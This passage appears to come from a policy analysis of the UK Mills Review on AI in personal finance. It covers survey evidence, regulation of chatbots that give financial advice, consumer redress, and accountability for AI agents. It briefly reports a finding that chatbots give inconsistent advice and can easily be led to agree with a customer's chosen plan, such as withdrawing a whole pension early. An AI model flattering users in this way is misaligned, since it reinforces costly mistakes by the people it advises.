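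The groups are useful for designing services. A cautious customer may want to see the evidence behind a recommendation, while a sceptic may prefer to phone someone. But Mills treats distrust as a sign that someone is aware of AI's limitations, and a person who has never used a chatbot may dislike the idea without knowing anything about how it fails. The questions that define the "over-reliant" group showed only that its members trusted AI and did not feel confident using it, which does not establish that they relied on it too much.

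Most participants in the FCA's focus groups wanted AI to help them rather than act for them. One said, "I don't mind suggestions, but at the end of the day, it's my decision." Many assumed that safeguards already existed.

### What people already do

Fewer people use AI for their finances than say they would. Yonder found that 16% of people who managed any part of their finances used AI to help, or about 15% of the whole sample. That matches a Canadian survey reported in Wealth Professional's *Financial professionals are trusted. So why are online sources often chosen?*, in which 15% had used AI tools for financial guidance in the past year.

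Most of this use involved no delegation. Among the 769 people who used AI for their finances, 72% had it explain or summarise information and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do. Some 24% uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That last group comes to about 108 people, or 2% of the sample. By contrast, 13% of all respondents said they would let AI see their bank accounts and other financial records in real time. (Mills's main text wrongly attributes this 13% to people who already use AI in finance, among whom the figure was 36%.)

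Few British customers have been offered an agent that connects to their bank account, so some may be willing to use one but have had no chance. The gap between 2% and 13% therefore does not prove that people were exaggerating. The 2% may also include people who gave AI access to a spreadsheet or an email account but never to their bank account.

Mills says that demand seems strongest for complex or high-stakes decisions, but the evidence comes partly from very small groups. Of the people who had sought debt advice in the past year, 45% used AI to help, but only about 2% of respondents had sought any. The 45% is therefore based on roughly 100 people, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 35% to 55%. The title of Marchant's *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice* (2026) shows how easily such figures mislead. The article reports that 29% of those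 who had looked for pension advice used AI, but only 5% of respondents had looked, so about 73 of the 5,026 respondents (1.5%) had used AI for pension advice.

The pattern may still be real, since use was also higher for investments than for most everyday products. It seems to conflict with older evidence collected by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the FCA works with other regulators, that people trusted generative AI less with financial or medical advice than with ordering food. Both findings could be true, because someone choosing a pension may distrust a chatbot but still ask it if she cannot afford an adviser.

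Between 62% and 80% of the AI users in Yonder's survey, depending on the product, said they compared the AI's advice with other information, and between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. MoneyAge's *Most Brits follow online financial advice without checking risks, study finds* reports nearly the opposite from a survey of 2,001 credit card holders by the lender Zable. That survey covered social media, podcasts, friends and family as well as AI, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in particular. Yonder's respondents were also least likely to compare sources when the product was a credit card. Both surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and people may count a glance at a second website as a comparison.

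Checking matters because the answers are often wrong. In a survey by the lender Capital One, 28% of people who used AI for their finances said it had given them incorrect information, and another 21% were not sure. The true figure could be higher, because people can report only the errors they notice.

### Mistaken beliefs about protection

Of the respondents, 40% knew that they would have no formal redress for bad investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool, 39% did not know, and 21% chose at least one complaint route that did not exist.

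Among people who used AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed they had a protection, almost twice the proportion in the whole sample, while 39% answered correctly. They were also less likely to say they did not know. Experience seems to have made people more certain without making them better informed, although people who assumed they were protected may also have felt freer to start using AI.

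This makes the willingness figures harder to interpret. Some current users might stop if they learned that they lack the protection they imagine, but providing that protection might attract others. When asked what would make them more likely to use AI for money, 32% of respondents chose clear rules protecting them if something went wrong, the most common answer. Direct debits are an encouraging precedent. Millions of people let companies take varying amounts from their accounts without approving each payment, and their banks must refund payments taken in error.

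### Who would gain and who might lose

Mills's most appealing argument is that agents could help people who have little time, knowledge or confidence. To benefit from a comparison website, a customer has to remember her renewal date, collect her details and read the exclusions. An agent could do all this for someone who wouldn't do it herself and, if it worked well, get her a better deal without her having to learn more about finance.

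Some of the people who might benefit from the autonomous version are interested in it. Yonder found that 28% of financially vulnerable respondents would use it, compared with 20% overall. But only 14% of respondents with a household income below £15,000 would, compared with 26% of those on £70,000 to £100,000. Financially vulnerable people have the least room for error. An agent that moves £200 into savings two days before the rent is due could leave them with a missed payment and a worse credit record.

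The evidence of over-reliance comes mainly from advisers. Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice to the public, told the Review that some clients did not believe its advisers when a chatbot had said something different. Others had already acted on bad AI advice and suffered for it. Mills heard similar accounts from the debt advice sector, and notes that misinformation can keep influencing people after it is corrected. Advisers mostly meet people in difficulty and are less likely to meet those a chatbot has helped, so their reports show that the harm happens but not how common it is.

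Chatbots can also be inconsistent and too agreeable. The consultancy Aon compared AI's retirement planning with human advice, according to mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*. It found that the same tool gave different recommendations from the same facts at different times, and that a customer set on one course could easily get it to agree. A man who wants to withdraw his whole pension at 55 could keep rephrasing the question until the chatbot gave the answer he wanted, and become more confident in his plan.

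Whether people will lose financial skills is harder to judge. Mills cites research on people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but that is a very different task from choosing a mortgage. In his survey, 57% of respondents were highly concerned about losing the ability to make financial decisions unaided. Mills replies that people may not need deep financial knowledge if a reliable agent can meet their goals, and that being able to question and control the agent may become more important.

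That reply works best for fully autonomous agents. When an agent asks for permission, the safeguard is the customer's judgement, and customers who have stopped following their finances will be worse at spotting a bad proposal. Yonder's respondents preferred an AI that asked first to one that acted alone. Years of routine approvals could dull people's judgement and so weaken the safeguard they prefer and rely on.

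Mills fears a divide between people who pay for AI and people who don't, because only 11% of AI users pay for a tool for personal use or study and companies often reserve their most capable models for subscribers. He offers no evidence that subscribers get better financial results, though, and free tools have been improving quickly. Someone who needs an overdraft explained doesn't need a paid model if a free one explains it correctly. The gap would matter more if only paying customers had agents that searched the market every day, because firms could then offer their worst prices to everyone else.

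Some people are unlikely to use AI for their money, whatever a subscription costs. According to Citizens Advice, 1.6 million UK adults have no phone, tablet or laptop, and 1.9 million households struggle to afford their mobile contract. Others don't want AI. In Yonder's survey, 24% of respondents said nothing on its list would make them more likely to use AI for money, and they tended to be older and poorer. They could lose out without ever using it if banks closed phone lines and branches because most customers had moved to chatbots. Mills wants firms to keep offering alternatives to AI, which may help these people more than any improvement in the technology.

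### A free public AI service

In Recommendation 7, Mills responds to unequal access by asking the FCA to consider bringing organisations together to develop a free AI service that would give people reliable, impartial information, guidance and support. It could cover pensions and savings, direct people to debt advice, explain how to complain, and help them recognise scams. He connects this to the FCA's legal duty to have regard to consumers' differing levels of experience and their need for accurate information.

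The FCA would act as convenor and sponsor. Mills thinks the Money and Pensions Service (MaPS), a public body that provides free guidance and funds debt advice, could play a central part in running the service. He suggests three ways to deliver it:

- The partners could join existing services together behind a single AI interface.
- They could commission a product from an outside company.
- The industry could run the service under governance designed to protect the public interest.

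Connecting existing services looks like the safest place to start, because MaPS already has human advisers an AI could refer people to and guidance written for British consumers. An outside company might build something better, but the public body would then depend on a supplier whose prices and models it did not control. An industry-run service would not need taxpayers' money, but a bank that helped pay for it might not want it to tell customers to move their savings elsewhere.

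The law firm A&O Shearman doubts that Mills has made the business case for a free service, given the other six recommendations and the public funding it would need. Mills does not estimate the cost. If two million people each had ten conversations a year at 5p a conversation, the computing would cost £1m a year. Keeping the answers on tax and benefits up to date, testing them, and paying human advisers to take referrals would probably cost much more.

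A more basic problem is that people might prefer ChatGPT to a public service. In Yonder's survey, 61% of those who used AI for their finances asked it to suggest what they should do. A public service that offered only information and guidance could not make personal recommendations. Someone who asked whether to pay off a credit card or save for a deposit might get a list of considerations from the public service and a direct answer from a chatbot.

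People also have to know the service exists. In the Canadian survey, only 6% had ever used a non-profit financial counselling or debt support service, and more than half did not know these existed. A British AI service would need to appear where people already look for help, perhaps in banking apps or commercial chatbots.

Debt advice would be a sensible but difficult first use. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) describes a MaPS-funded study by the Money Advice Liaison Group and the AI firm Wyser. They concluded that self-service AI would need strong safeguards because debt is complex, vulnerability is widespread and public trust is lacking. They also proposed a three-level roadmap for using AI in debt advice, which could let a public service begin with low-risk tasks. For example, an AI that helped clients list their debts before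 they spoke to an adviser would save time without making decisions for them.

The FCA has shown little public enthusiasm for the service. Alder's statement on publication day did not mention it, and it is probably the one recommendation Rusu left out in October. MaPS could still develop a smaller version without waiting for the FCA to lead.

### Evidence that would settle the question

More opinion research is likely. The consumer organisation Which? (2026) told the Review that it was looking for more ways to learn what people think of new AI services. But another survey about hypothetical products would not reduce the main uncertainty.

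A field trial would be more useful. A bank in the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme could offer 10,000 customers a real agent to manage their savings, and promise half of them, chosen at random, a refund of any loss caused by the agent's mistakes. The bank would record how many customers connected an account, what limits they set and how many were still using the agent after six months. If 15% of those with the guarantee signed up and stayed, Mills's figure of one in five would look about right. If only 2% did, most of the people who answered "probably" were just being polite. The difference between the two halves would show how much protection matters to people when their own money is at stake.

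The same trial could test over-reliance. With the participants' prior consent, researchers could occasionally have the agent propose a clearly worse account, and cancel the transfer if the customer approved it. If a smaller proportion of customers caught the error in the sixth month than in the first, that would be much better evidence of fading judgement than essays written with ChatGPT. The bank could also check whether low-income customers, whom Mills most wants to help, earned more interest with the agent than without it.

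For recommendation 7, MaPS could take 500 questions people have asked its advisers, remove the personal details, and put them to a prototype and the leading free chatbots. Experienced debt and pensions advisers could then mark the answers without knowing which system wrote them. If the free chatbots did as well as the prototype, the money would be better spent on human advisers.

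## Whether chatbots that help with money should be regulated

About one in seven bank customers in Yonder's survey used AI to help with their finances, and most of those users did not know what redress they would have for bad advice. Their redress depends largely on whether the chatbot falls inside the regulatory perimeter. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, the FCA says it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably come within its remit. The legal tests do not separate these two kinds of chatbot as clearly.

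### The tests for authorisation

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who carries on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. An activity is generally regulated if it meets three conditions:

- It is on a list set by Treasury order. The list includes advising on investments, arranging deals in them, broking credit and counselling people about their debts.
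- It relates to a listed product, such as a share, a fund, a personal pension or an insurance policy. Recommending one ordinary savings account over another needs no authorisation, even when a human does it.
- The company carries it on "by way of business".

The FCA explains these conditions in its Perimeter Guidance Manual, which does not bind the courts. The factors relevant to the business condition include how regularly the company carries on the activity, whether the activity has a commercial purpose, how large the activity is, and what share of the company's activities it makes up. The condition is narrower for most investment activities, because the activity must amount to a business in its own right.

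Separate rules cover financial promotions. An unauthorised company acting in the course of business may not invite or induce people to invest unless an authorised firm has approved the content or an exemption applies. These rules can apply to a company that gives no advice, such as one that pays influencers to praise a trading app. A neutral explanation of how funds work is not a promotion, because it does not try to persuade anyone to buy.

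The boundary between advice and guidance also depends on whether a company is authorised. Since 2018, most authorised firms, such as Barclays, have counted as giving regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation. Unauthorised companies, such as OpenAI, face an older and wider test, which covers any advice on the merits of buying, selling or keeping a particular investment, even if it is not tailored to the customer.

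### Four questions about a pension

Suppose a 56-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has £60,000 in an old workplace pension, £25,000 in a personal pension and £9,000 of credit card debt, and then asks it four questions.

The user first asks the chatbot, "What is a pension?" The answer is information, and nobody needs authorisation to give it. The details he has typed in do not change that if the chatbot does not use them.

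Next he asks, "What are my options?" A list of things he could do with his pensions is still information. Even a general opinion, such as that shares usually beat cash over twenty years, does not concern a particular investment. But advising a borrower on how to pay off a particular debt is a regulated activity, even if the advice doesn't mention an investment. A chatbot that tells him to clear the card with tax-free cash from his pension may already be giving regulated advice. Charities that give free debt advice generally need authorisation, so a chatbot would not be exempt just because it is free.

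His third question is "Which fund should I buy?" If the chatbot names one fund and explains why it suits his age and debts, the answer looks like advice under either test. If it lists three funds with their charges, the answer may still count as information, though a slanted selection could amount to a recommendation.

It is less obvious who is giving the advice. Under the manual, the provider of investment software that produces "buy" and "sell" signals is generally the one advising, unless the user controls the settings and inputs so closely that the signals are really his own. The man in the example has supplied only a question. An experienced investor who asks for every global fund charging under 0.2% and holding over 1,000 shares is closer to running a search. The chatbot's provider could therefore be advising one of them and not the other.

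Finally, the user might ask the chatbot to buy the fund for him. If a company's agent chooses the fund, completes the form and places the order, the company is probably arranging a deal in investments. It may also be providing a payment service if the agent moves the money from his bank. The rules exclude companies that merely let two parties communicate, as a telephone network does, but this kind of agent does much more than that.

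### General-purpose and purpose-built tools

The business condition is probably the FCA's best ground for treating general-purpose chatbots as unregulated. A company that sells a pension chatbot is plainly in the business of helping people with pensions. Questions about funds make up a small part of what people ask ChatGPT, so OpenAI can argue that it is not in the business of advising on investments.

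That argument gets weaker as use grows. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million British users and 0.5% of them ask it each month which fund to buy. The company would be giving up to 100,000 recommendations a month, more than most advice firms could give in a year. These would still be a tiny share of the chatbot's conversations. Under the manual, both scale and share are relevant, but there is no formula for weighing them against each other.

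AI companies may have other defences. One exclusion protects newspapers, broadcasters and regularly updated information services whose main purpose is not investment advice. Its drafters had publications in mind, and it probably would not cover a private conversation about someone's pension. Another exclusion can protect firms that operate from abroad and deal with British customers who approach them without being solicited. This may matter a good deal because the largest chatbot companies are American.

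The solicitor Gareth Fatchett thinks the FCA has been too quick to treat these companies as outside its remit. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he writes that the FCA's conclusion deserves "serious scrutiny", but accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

The FCA's guidance on AI agents, published in November, gives his case some support. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA told technology companies to assess what their agents actually do, and warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that an app which only presents information at launch can come within the regulatory perimeter as its maker adds functions. The label "general-purpose" describes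 how a company designed its product, and is a poor guide to what a particular customer was told.

The FCA also acknowledged that the analysis can be complex when a language model relies on personalised context. A chatbot may have stored details of a user's debts from a conversation last month. If she now asks only whether a certain fund is any good, it could use those details to give her a personal recommendation she never requested, and a lawyer reading only that day's exchange might not realise it was personal.

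### Redress outside the perimeter

Suppose the chatbot persuades the 56-year-old to move his personal pension without mentioning that he will lose a guarantee worth £8,000. If an authorised adviser had made the same mistake, he could have complained to the adviser and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation. If the adviser had gone out of business, he could have claimed up to £85,000 from the industry-funded Financial Services Compensation Scheme. The Consumer Duty would also have required the adviser to avoid causing him foreseeable harm.

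He has none of these protections against the maker of an unregulated chatbot. International Adviser reports that in the FCA's July survey of young investors and would-be investors, 32% thought one of the two bodies would compensate them if they lost money by acting on AI advice.

He still has some protection when he later deals with regulated firms. If he buys the new fund through an authorised investment platform and the platform mislays his money, he can complain to the Ombudsman. But he would usually have no claim against the platform just because the fund was a bad choice for him.

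General consumer law protects chatbot users less than financial regulation would. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that sells a service must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and cannot use its terms to remove that duty. A subscriber who pays £20 a month could rely on this, but would have to prove that the chatbot's mistake came from a lack of care. The company would reply that even a carefully built language model sometimes gets things wrong. Someone who uses the free version is in a weaker position, because most of these rights depend on a contract with a price, and it is uncertain how far personal data can count as payment.

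A user could also sue for negligence. The court would consider whether the company had taken responsibility for the advice and whether it was reasonable for the user to rely on it. A prominent warning would count against the user on both points. The disclaimers the FCA has requested might therefore stop some people from acting on bad advice, but would make it harder for those who still act on it to recover their losses.

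Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. This power is better suited to punishing a company that falsely advertises its chatbot as FCA-approved than one that acted in good faith but whose chatbot gave one customer a wrong answer about his pension.

### How often the answers are wrong

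In November 2025, the consumer organisation Which? published probably the best-known British test of AI tools. It asked six tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and its experts marked the answers for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64%, and Meta AI came last with 55%. These are overall marks, not percentages of correct answers.

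In one of its questions, Which? deliberately made a mistake, asking how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000 when the limit for paying into these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave investment suggestions that could have led a saver to break the rules.

Models have done much better in professional exams. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), by researchers from New York University and the investment start-up GoodFin, tested 23 models on mock questions for the hardest of the three exams that investment analysts take. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 79%, which the researchers considered comfortably enough to pass.

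The two results are compatible because an exam question supplies all the relevant facts accurately, while customers leave things out and get things wrong. A chatbot that can state the ISA rules without error may still fail to correct someone who has misremembered them. The Which? question is more informative for a regulator, because real users make that sort of mistake.

Both tests are now outdated measures of what chatbots can do. OpenAI responded to Which? by pointing to GPT-5.1, which it had released only days before the results and has since replaced. Current systems may well catch the false allowance. A new test should therefore check for types of error, such as accepting a false premise or failing to ask about a debt, and report how much each mistake would cost. A chatbot that is wrong about the colour of a tax form 10% of the time is safer than one that wrongly tells 1% of users to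 give up a pension guarantee.

It should also have human advisers answer the same questions, because authorised advice is sometimes very poor. When the FCA examined the advice that steelworkers received about leaving the British Steel Pension Scheme, it found nearly half of it unsuitable. Because the steelworkers' advisers were regulated, the FCA could set up a scheme that made firms review their advice and pay compensation. Chatbot users would not gain an equivalent right to a review and compensation just because chatbots made fewer errors.

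### Where to draw the line

The broadest approach would regulate AI tools according to their influence on financial decisions. The Mills Review found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and warned that these tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight. Jonathan Herbst, global head of financial services at Norton Rose Fulbright, told International Adviser that the Review raises the question of how the rules should adapt if people come to rely on a few large technology companies for these decisions. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the Review's attention to the boundary of regulation, partly because its members, like other firms, want equal rules for competing services.

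Chatbots with more influence can do more harm, since a bad answer repeated to a million people does more damage than one adviser's mistake. But newspapers, best-selling authors and popular websites also influence what people do with their money, mostly without authorisation, so supporters of regulating chatbots by their influence would have to explain why chatbots differ. Their best answer is that a chatbot learns a user's circumstances and tells her what to do about them, while a newspaper prints the same column for everyone. That would justify regulating personal recommendations rather than influence in general.

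The FCA prefers to regulate the activity, so the test is the same for a human and a machine. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that Mills found this basis for the regulatory perimeter broadly sound and did not propose an immediate extension. However, the business condition can let a very large company give a great deal of advice without authorisation because it does so many other things as well. If the FCA accepts that result, it should defend it openly. It would be hard to explain to the provider of a small pensions app why it needs authorisation for 500 recommendations a month when a technology company does not need it for 100,000.

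A middle course would be to use the Designated Activities Regime, which Parliament created in 2023. It allows the Treasury to designate a specific activity connected with financial markets or products, and the FCA then makes rules for anyone who does it, without requiring full authorisation. The Treasury has already used the regime for short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall. It could also designate using AI to give British consumers personalised recommendations about named investments. The FCA might then require companies to test their chatbots' answers, disclose any commission and correct known errors quickly.

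This would focus regulation on the answers most likely to cost people money and leave general explanations unregulated. It would not automatically give users access to the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme, so the Treasury would need to provide for redress separately. The FCA might also struggle to inspect a company based in California. Even so, the Regime seems more suitable than full authorisation, which would impose rules about capital and senior managers on a company whose main product has little to do with finance.

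Others would leave cheap help unregulated, because few consumers take traditional advice and most of the rest would otherwise get no help. Suppose 1,000 people who would never pay an adviser ask a chatbot about their old pensions. It helps 900 of them move to cheaper funds, saving £300 each, and leads the other 100 to give up guarantees worth £1,000 each. The group saves £270,000 and loses £100,000, so a rule that made the chatbot refuse such questions would leave them £170,000 worse off overall.

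This calculation does not help the 100 people who lost money, though. Compensating all of them would cost £100 per user, which a company could recover from subscribers but not easily from people who pay nothing. The case for leaving chatbots unregulated is therefore strongest for explanations and low-cost choices, where mistakes cost little to fix, and weak for pension transfers and serious debts, where one wrong answer can cost more than years of small savings.

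### What Mills recommended

In Recommendation 1, Mills first calls for the FCA to review the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose language models operating outside the regulatory perimeter by 6 January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. The FCA would examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and managing debt. This includes cash savings, so the FCA would also be looking at some help that nobody needs authorisation to give.

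Mills calls the review a foundational action because people increasingly use these tools to manage their finances and may expect protections that do not exist. After the review, the FCA could amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or keep its present approach. In the meantime, Mills wants the FCA to monitor the market, talk to the companies, intervene where necessary, and strengthen its agreements with other authorities about who does what.

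Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, published by a company that sells AI to financial firms, reports that Mills also asks the FCA to monitor whether it could later adjust targeted support so that authorised firms can use AI to tailor suggestions more closely to each customer. A pension provider might then base a suggestion on a customer's own debts rather than on what suits people like her. This could draw some people back from unregulated chatbots without imposing rules on the chatbots' makers, and the provider would remain answerable for the suggestion.

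For the longer term, Mills proposes that the FCA seek wider powers, which he divides among three regimes:

- The Critical Third Parties regime would help if a model used by many banks stopped working, but it was not designed to deal with a bad answer about a pension.
- The Designated Activities Regime could set standards for the answers themselves.
- The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act allows the Competition and Markets Authority to impose conduct requirements on technology companies with entrenched market power. Powers under it would be more useful against a dominant chatbot that favoured its commercial partners than against one that was simply inaccurate.

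None of these would close the whole gap. An honest but inaccurate chatbot from a small company would escape two of the three.

### What the FCA and the AI companies have done since

The FCA does not appear to have announced the start of the review or its terms. Recommendation 1 is probably among the six that Rusu said the FCA was incorporating into its current work, so officials may already be gathering evidence without announcing a separate exercise. If so, the AI companies and consumer groups that could supply evidence may not know that the FCA wants it.

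The November guidance lists the activities for which a technology company may need authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. Albu reports that the FCA also said it has powers to intervene where companies offer regulated services without authorisation, and will use them if it has to. The regulator wants AI companies to back their disclaimers with operational safeguards, which goes further than Rusu's request in October. It plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, where officials, financial firms and technology companies will work together on the policy questions.

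The law is clearest for agents that move money or arrange deals. The review that Mills proposed would deal with chatbots that only talk, which far more people use. The Treasury can add an activity to either regime by secondary legislation, which takes much less parliamentary time than a new Act. That is still legislative change, so the FCA's public refusal to advocate legislative change on AI, reported by Professional Adviser, may rule out advocating even this.

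The large AI companies do not appear to have taken a public position on whether their chatbots should come within the regulatory perimeter. They have mostly defended the warnings they already give. In response to the Which? test, Google said its Gemini app reminds users to check its answers and recommends consulting a qualified professional on sensitive subjects such as finance. Microsoft said it encouraged people to verify Copilot's answers. OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a suitable professional is involved. If that applied to investment advice, the man asking which fund to buy would be breaking OpenAI's rules, even though ChatGPT answered him.

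### Findings that would justify each outcome

A review lasting a few months could find out what chatbots tell people about money and what those people do next, though it could not follow them to retirement. Researchers could pose as customers in 1,000 conversations with the most popular tools and record how often each one named a particular product, asked about debts or made a costly mistake. The FCA could also return to the roughly 770 people in Yonder's survey who used AI for their finances and ask what they had bought, borrowed or cancelled as a result. The chatbot companies could supply the number of British conversations about each product, though the FCA may have to rely on their cooperation.

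Keeping the present approach would be reasonable if most people used chatbots for explanations, the chatbots rarely recommended a specific product, and people who acted on a suggestion usually did at least as well as similar people who had no help. A few serious errors would not change that, since human advisers make them too. The FCA would still need to tell the public plainly that they cannot take complaints about a chatbot's answers to an ombudsman.

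New guidance would be the right response if the main problem were uncertainty about what counts as regulated advice. The FCA could test this by giving the same 100 chatbot transcripts to several lawyers who specialise in the regulatory perimeter and asking which transcripts contain such advice. If the lawyers disagreed about 40 of them, companies could not be expected to know either, and worked examples on memory, prompts and the business condition would help. Better guidance would achieve little if the lawyers agreed but users were still being harmed.

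A request to change the law would need evidence that chatbots regularly steer people towards particular products or decisions, that people act on this and some lose substantial amounts, and that present law does not reach the companies responsible. The first two could justify standards under the Designated Activities Regime that cover pensions, investments and debt but not general questions about money. The size of people's losses should determine whether the Treasury also gives them access to the Ombudsman.

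If the third condition failed because the law already covered the companies, as Fatchett suspects, the FCA would need to enforce its existing rules, which it could do without Parliament. It would start with a company that gives personal recommendations on a large scale. A sudden demand for authorisation might lead that company to block all questions about money, so the FCA would do better to give it a deadline to apply or change its product.

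## Who answers for what an AI agent does

When a chatbot recommends a fund, the customer still decides whether to buy it. An agent can buy the fund itself, and if it buys the wrong one, somebody has to answer for the mistake. The agent cannot, because AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot be sued or prosecuted. Mills cites the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, on this point.

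When a bank or insurer runs the agent, the firm and its executives remain responsible, though a regulator may struggle to prove that any one of them was at fault. It is often unclear who is responsible when customers use their own agents.

### Reasonable steps when a firm runs the agent

Suppose a lender's AI agent wrongly refuses loans to people with irregular earnings. Under the Senior Managers Regime, to discipline the executive in charge of lending, the FCA has to prove that the lender broke a rule, that she was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and that she failed to do what a reasonable person in her position would have done. Parliament first legislated to make executives prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulators.

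An executive would normally need to understand what the agent does, appoint competent people to run it, act on warning signs and keep records, but no checklist guarantees that she has done enough. The FCA has to judge her by what she knew or should have known at the time.

An executive can be fined for relying on a supplier's assurance without proper checks. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by Sabis, a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on Sabis's assurance that it was ready without making sure TSB checked that Sabis's own suppliers were ready. An executive who accepted an AI company's general assurance that its model was fair could fail in the same way.

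TSB's executives at least knew the date of the change. An AI supplier may update its model several times a year. Suppose a lender tests its agent in January and finds that it refuses 12% of self-employed applicants. After the supplier updates the model in March, the figure rises to 15%, which is 60 more refusals a month if 2,000 self-employed people apply. The new model may be better at spotting people who cannot repay, or it may be misreading applicants' tax returns. The executive will find out which only if someone measures refusals for that group and investigates the rise.

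She could require the supplier to give notice of updates, run both versions on the same 1,000 past applications before switching, and keep the old version available for a while. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get any of this from a large AI company. According to Albu, the FCA still expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and how to control them in real time and under stress. If a lender cannot find out when its model changes, the reasonable step may be to give the agent less to do.

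### Control on paper

At the highest level of autonomy, where people only monitor results, Mills considers accountability clear but "harder to exercise". The responsible executive will have less influence over any one decision. Mills also regards personal accountability as a protection in a technological arms race, because a firm might treat fines as a business cost, while an executive could lose her career.

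The regime could also punish an executive for a system she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. But if nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake, the executive may have done everything reasonable, leaving the FCA with no individual to discipline.

The answer to both objections is that the executive chose to let the agent act alone. If she could not monitor it properly, a reasonable person in her position would have had staff approve its decisions. On that reading, the existing rules are quite demanding, but no regulator appears to have disciplined an executive on this basis.

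Approval helps only if staff notice errors. Mills warns that reviewers may have too many cases, lack the right information or trust the software too readily, and research from medicine supports him. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to under 50%.

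A loan application is very different from a mammogram, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. But a bank's reviewers would have a harder task in one way, because real errors would probably be rarer than the planted ones, and people struggle to stay alert for rare events.

A bank cannot judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the software, because overruling one decision in 200 may mean that the software is very good or that the reviewers have stopped reading. The bank could find out which by adding 50 deliberately wrong decisions to the queue each month and cancelling any that the reviewers approved. Catching 45 of them would give the executive good evidence of having taken reasonable steps, while catching only 10 would show that human approval was largely a formality.

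### A thousand small decisions under the Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty also raises a problem, because the firm must show that its customers got good outcomes. Suppose a bank's own agent moves a customer's spare cash between her current and savings accounts three times a day, or about 1,100 times a year. If each transfer costs her 3p in lost interest, she loses about £33 over the year. She would probably never notice, and no single transfer would be worth a complaint.

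One-off consent may not cover all these decisions, but asking her before every transfer would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and she would soon press "yes" without reading. The bank could instead ask for her consent again when something important changes, such as when it raises the agent's limit or her salary stops arriving.

The bank could check understanding by asking a sample of customers whether the agent may lock their money away for a year. If a third answered wrongly, their ticked boxes would be poor evidence of informed consent.

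Fair value depends on how much the customer has saved. If the agent costs £4 a month and earns an extra percentage point of interest, a customer needs £4,800 in savings to cover the £48 annual fee. Someone with £2,000 would pay £48 to gain £20. The bank would have to check results separately for customers with small balances, because they could lose money even if the average customer might gain.

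Mills may overestimate how hard it will be to prove good outcomes for savings. An agent can record every transfer and the reason for it, which few human advisers do. The bank could also compare each customer's annual return with what they would have earned in its best easy-access account. That comparison is much harder for insurance or pensions, where a customer may not discover a bad choice for years.

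### Recommendation 3 and model risk management

Under recommendation 3, the FCA would track firms' use of autonomous AI, clarify the rules and set firmer expectations about evidence. Firms would have to detect when an agent went outside set limits and deal with the cause. The FCA would use what its supervisors learned to decide whether the rules needed to change. TheCityUK's members particularly wanted clarity where a service depends on a complex chain of suppliers, including unregulated technology companies.

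Much of the work would fall to model risk management, the process in which a bank lists its models, has independent staff test them and restricts their use. Banks developed it for models that stay the same between releases, such as a credit-scoring formula that gives the same answers in June as it did when tested in January. AI models need continuous monitoring instead. With an agent, the bank would also have to test the instructions it follows, the data it can access and the payments it can make, since a change to any of these could alter the result even if the supplier had not changed the model.

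The PRA's 2023 principles on model risk apply only to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so most firms the FCA supervises have nothing similar. Mills wants the FCA and the PRA to support better methods for managing AI models' risks to customers, including at smaller firms. A bank's full process would be far too much for a mortgage broker with 12 staff, but the broker might reasonably keep a list of its AI tools with a named person for each, rerun 50 test cases every month, and make sure someone knows how to turn each tool off.

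### What a customer's own agent needs

Suppose a customer uses an agent made by a technology company that the FCA does not authorise. She tells it to keep her savings earning a good rate and lets it move up to £5,000 a month between accounts at several banks. Mills identifies six "building blocks" that such an arrangement needs: data, identity, delegation, payments, liability and audit.

The agent needs data about a customer's goals, the market, and the results of its own actions. If its data show that she wants a high rate but not that she needs £3,000 in August, it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Her information is spread across several providers, and there is no universal catalogue of products that software can read.

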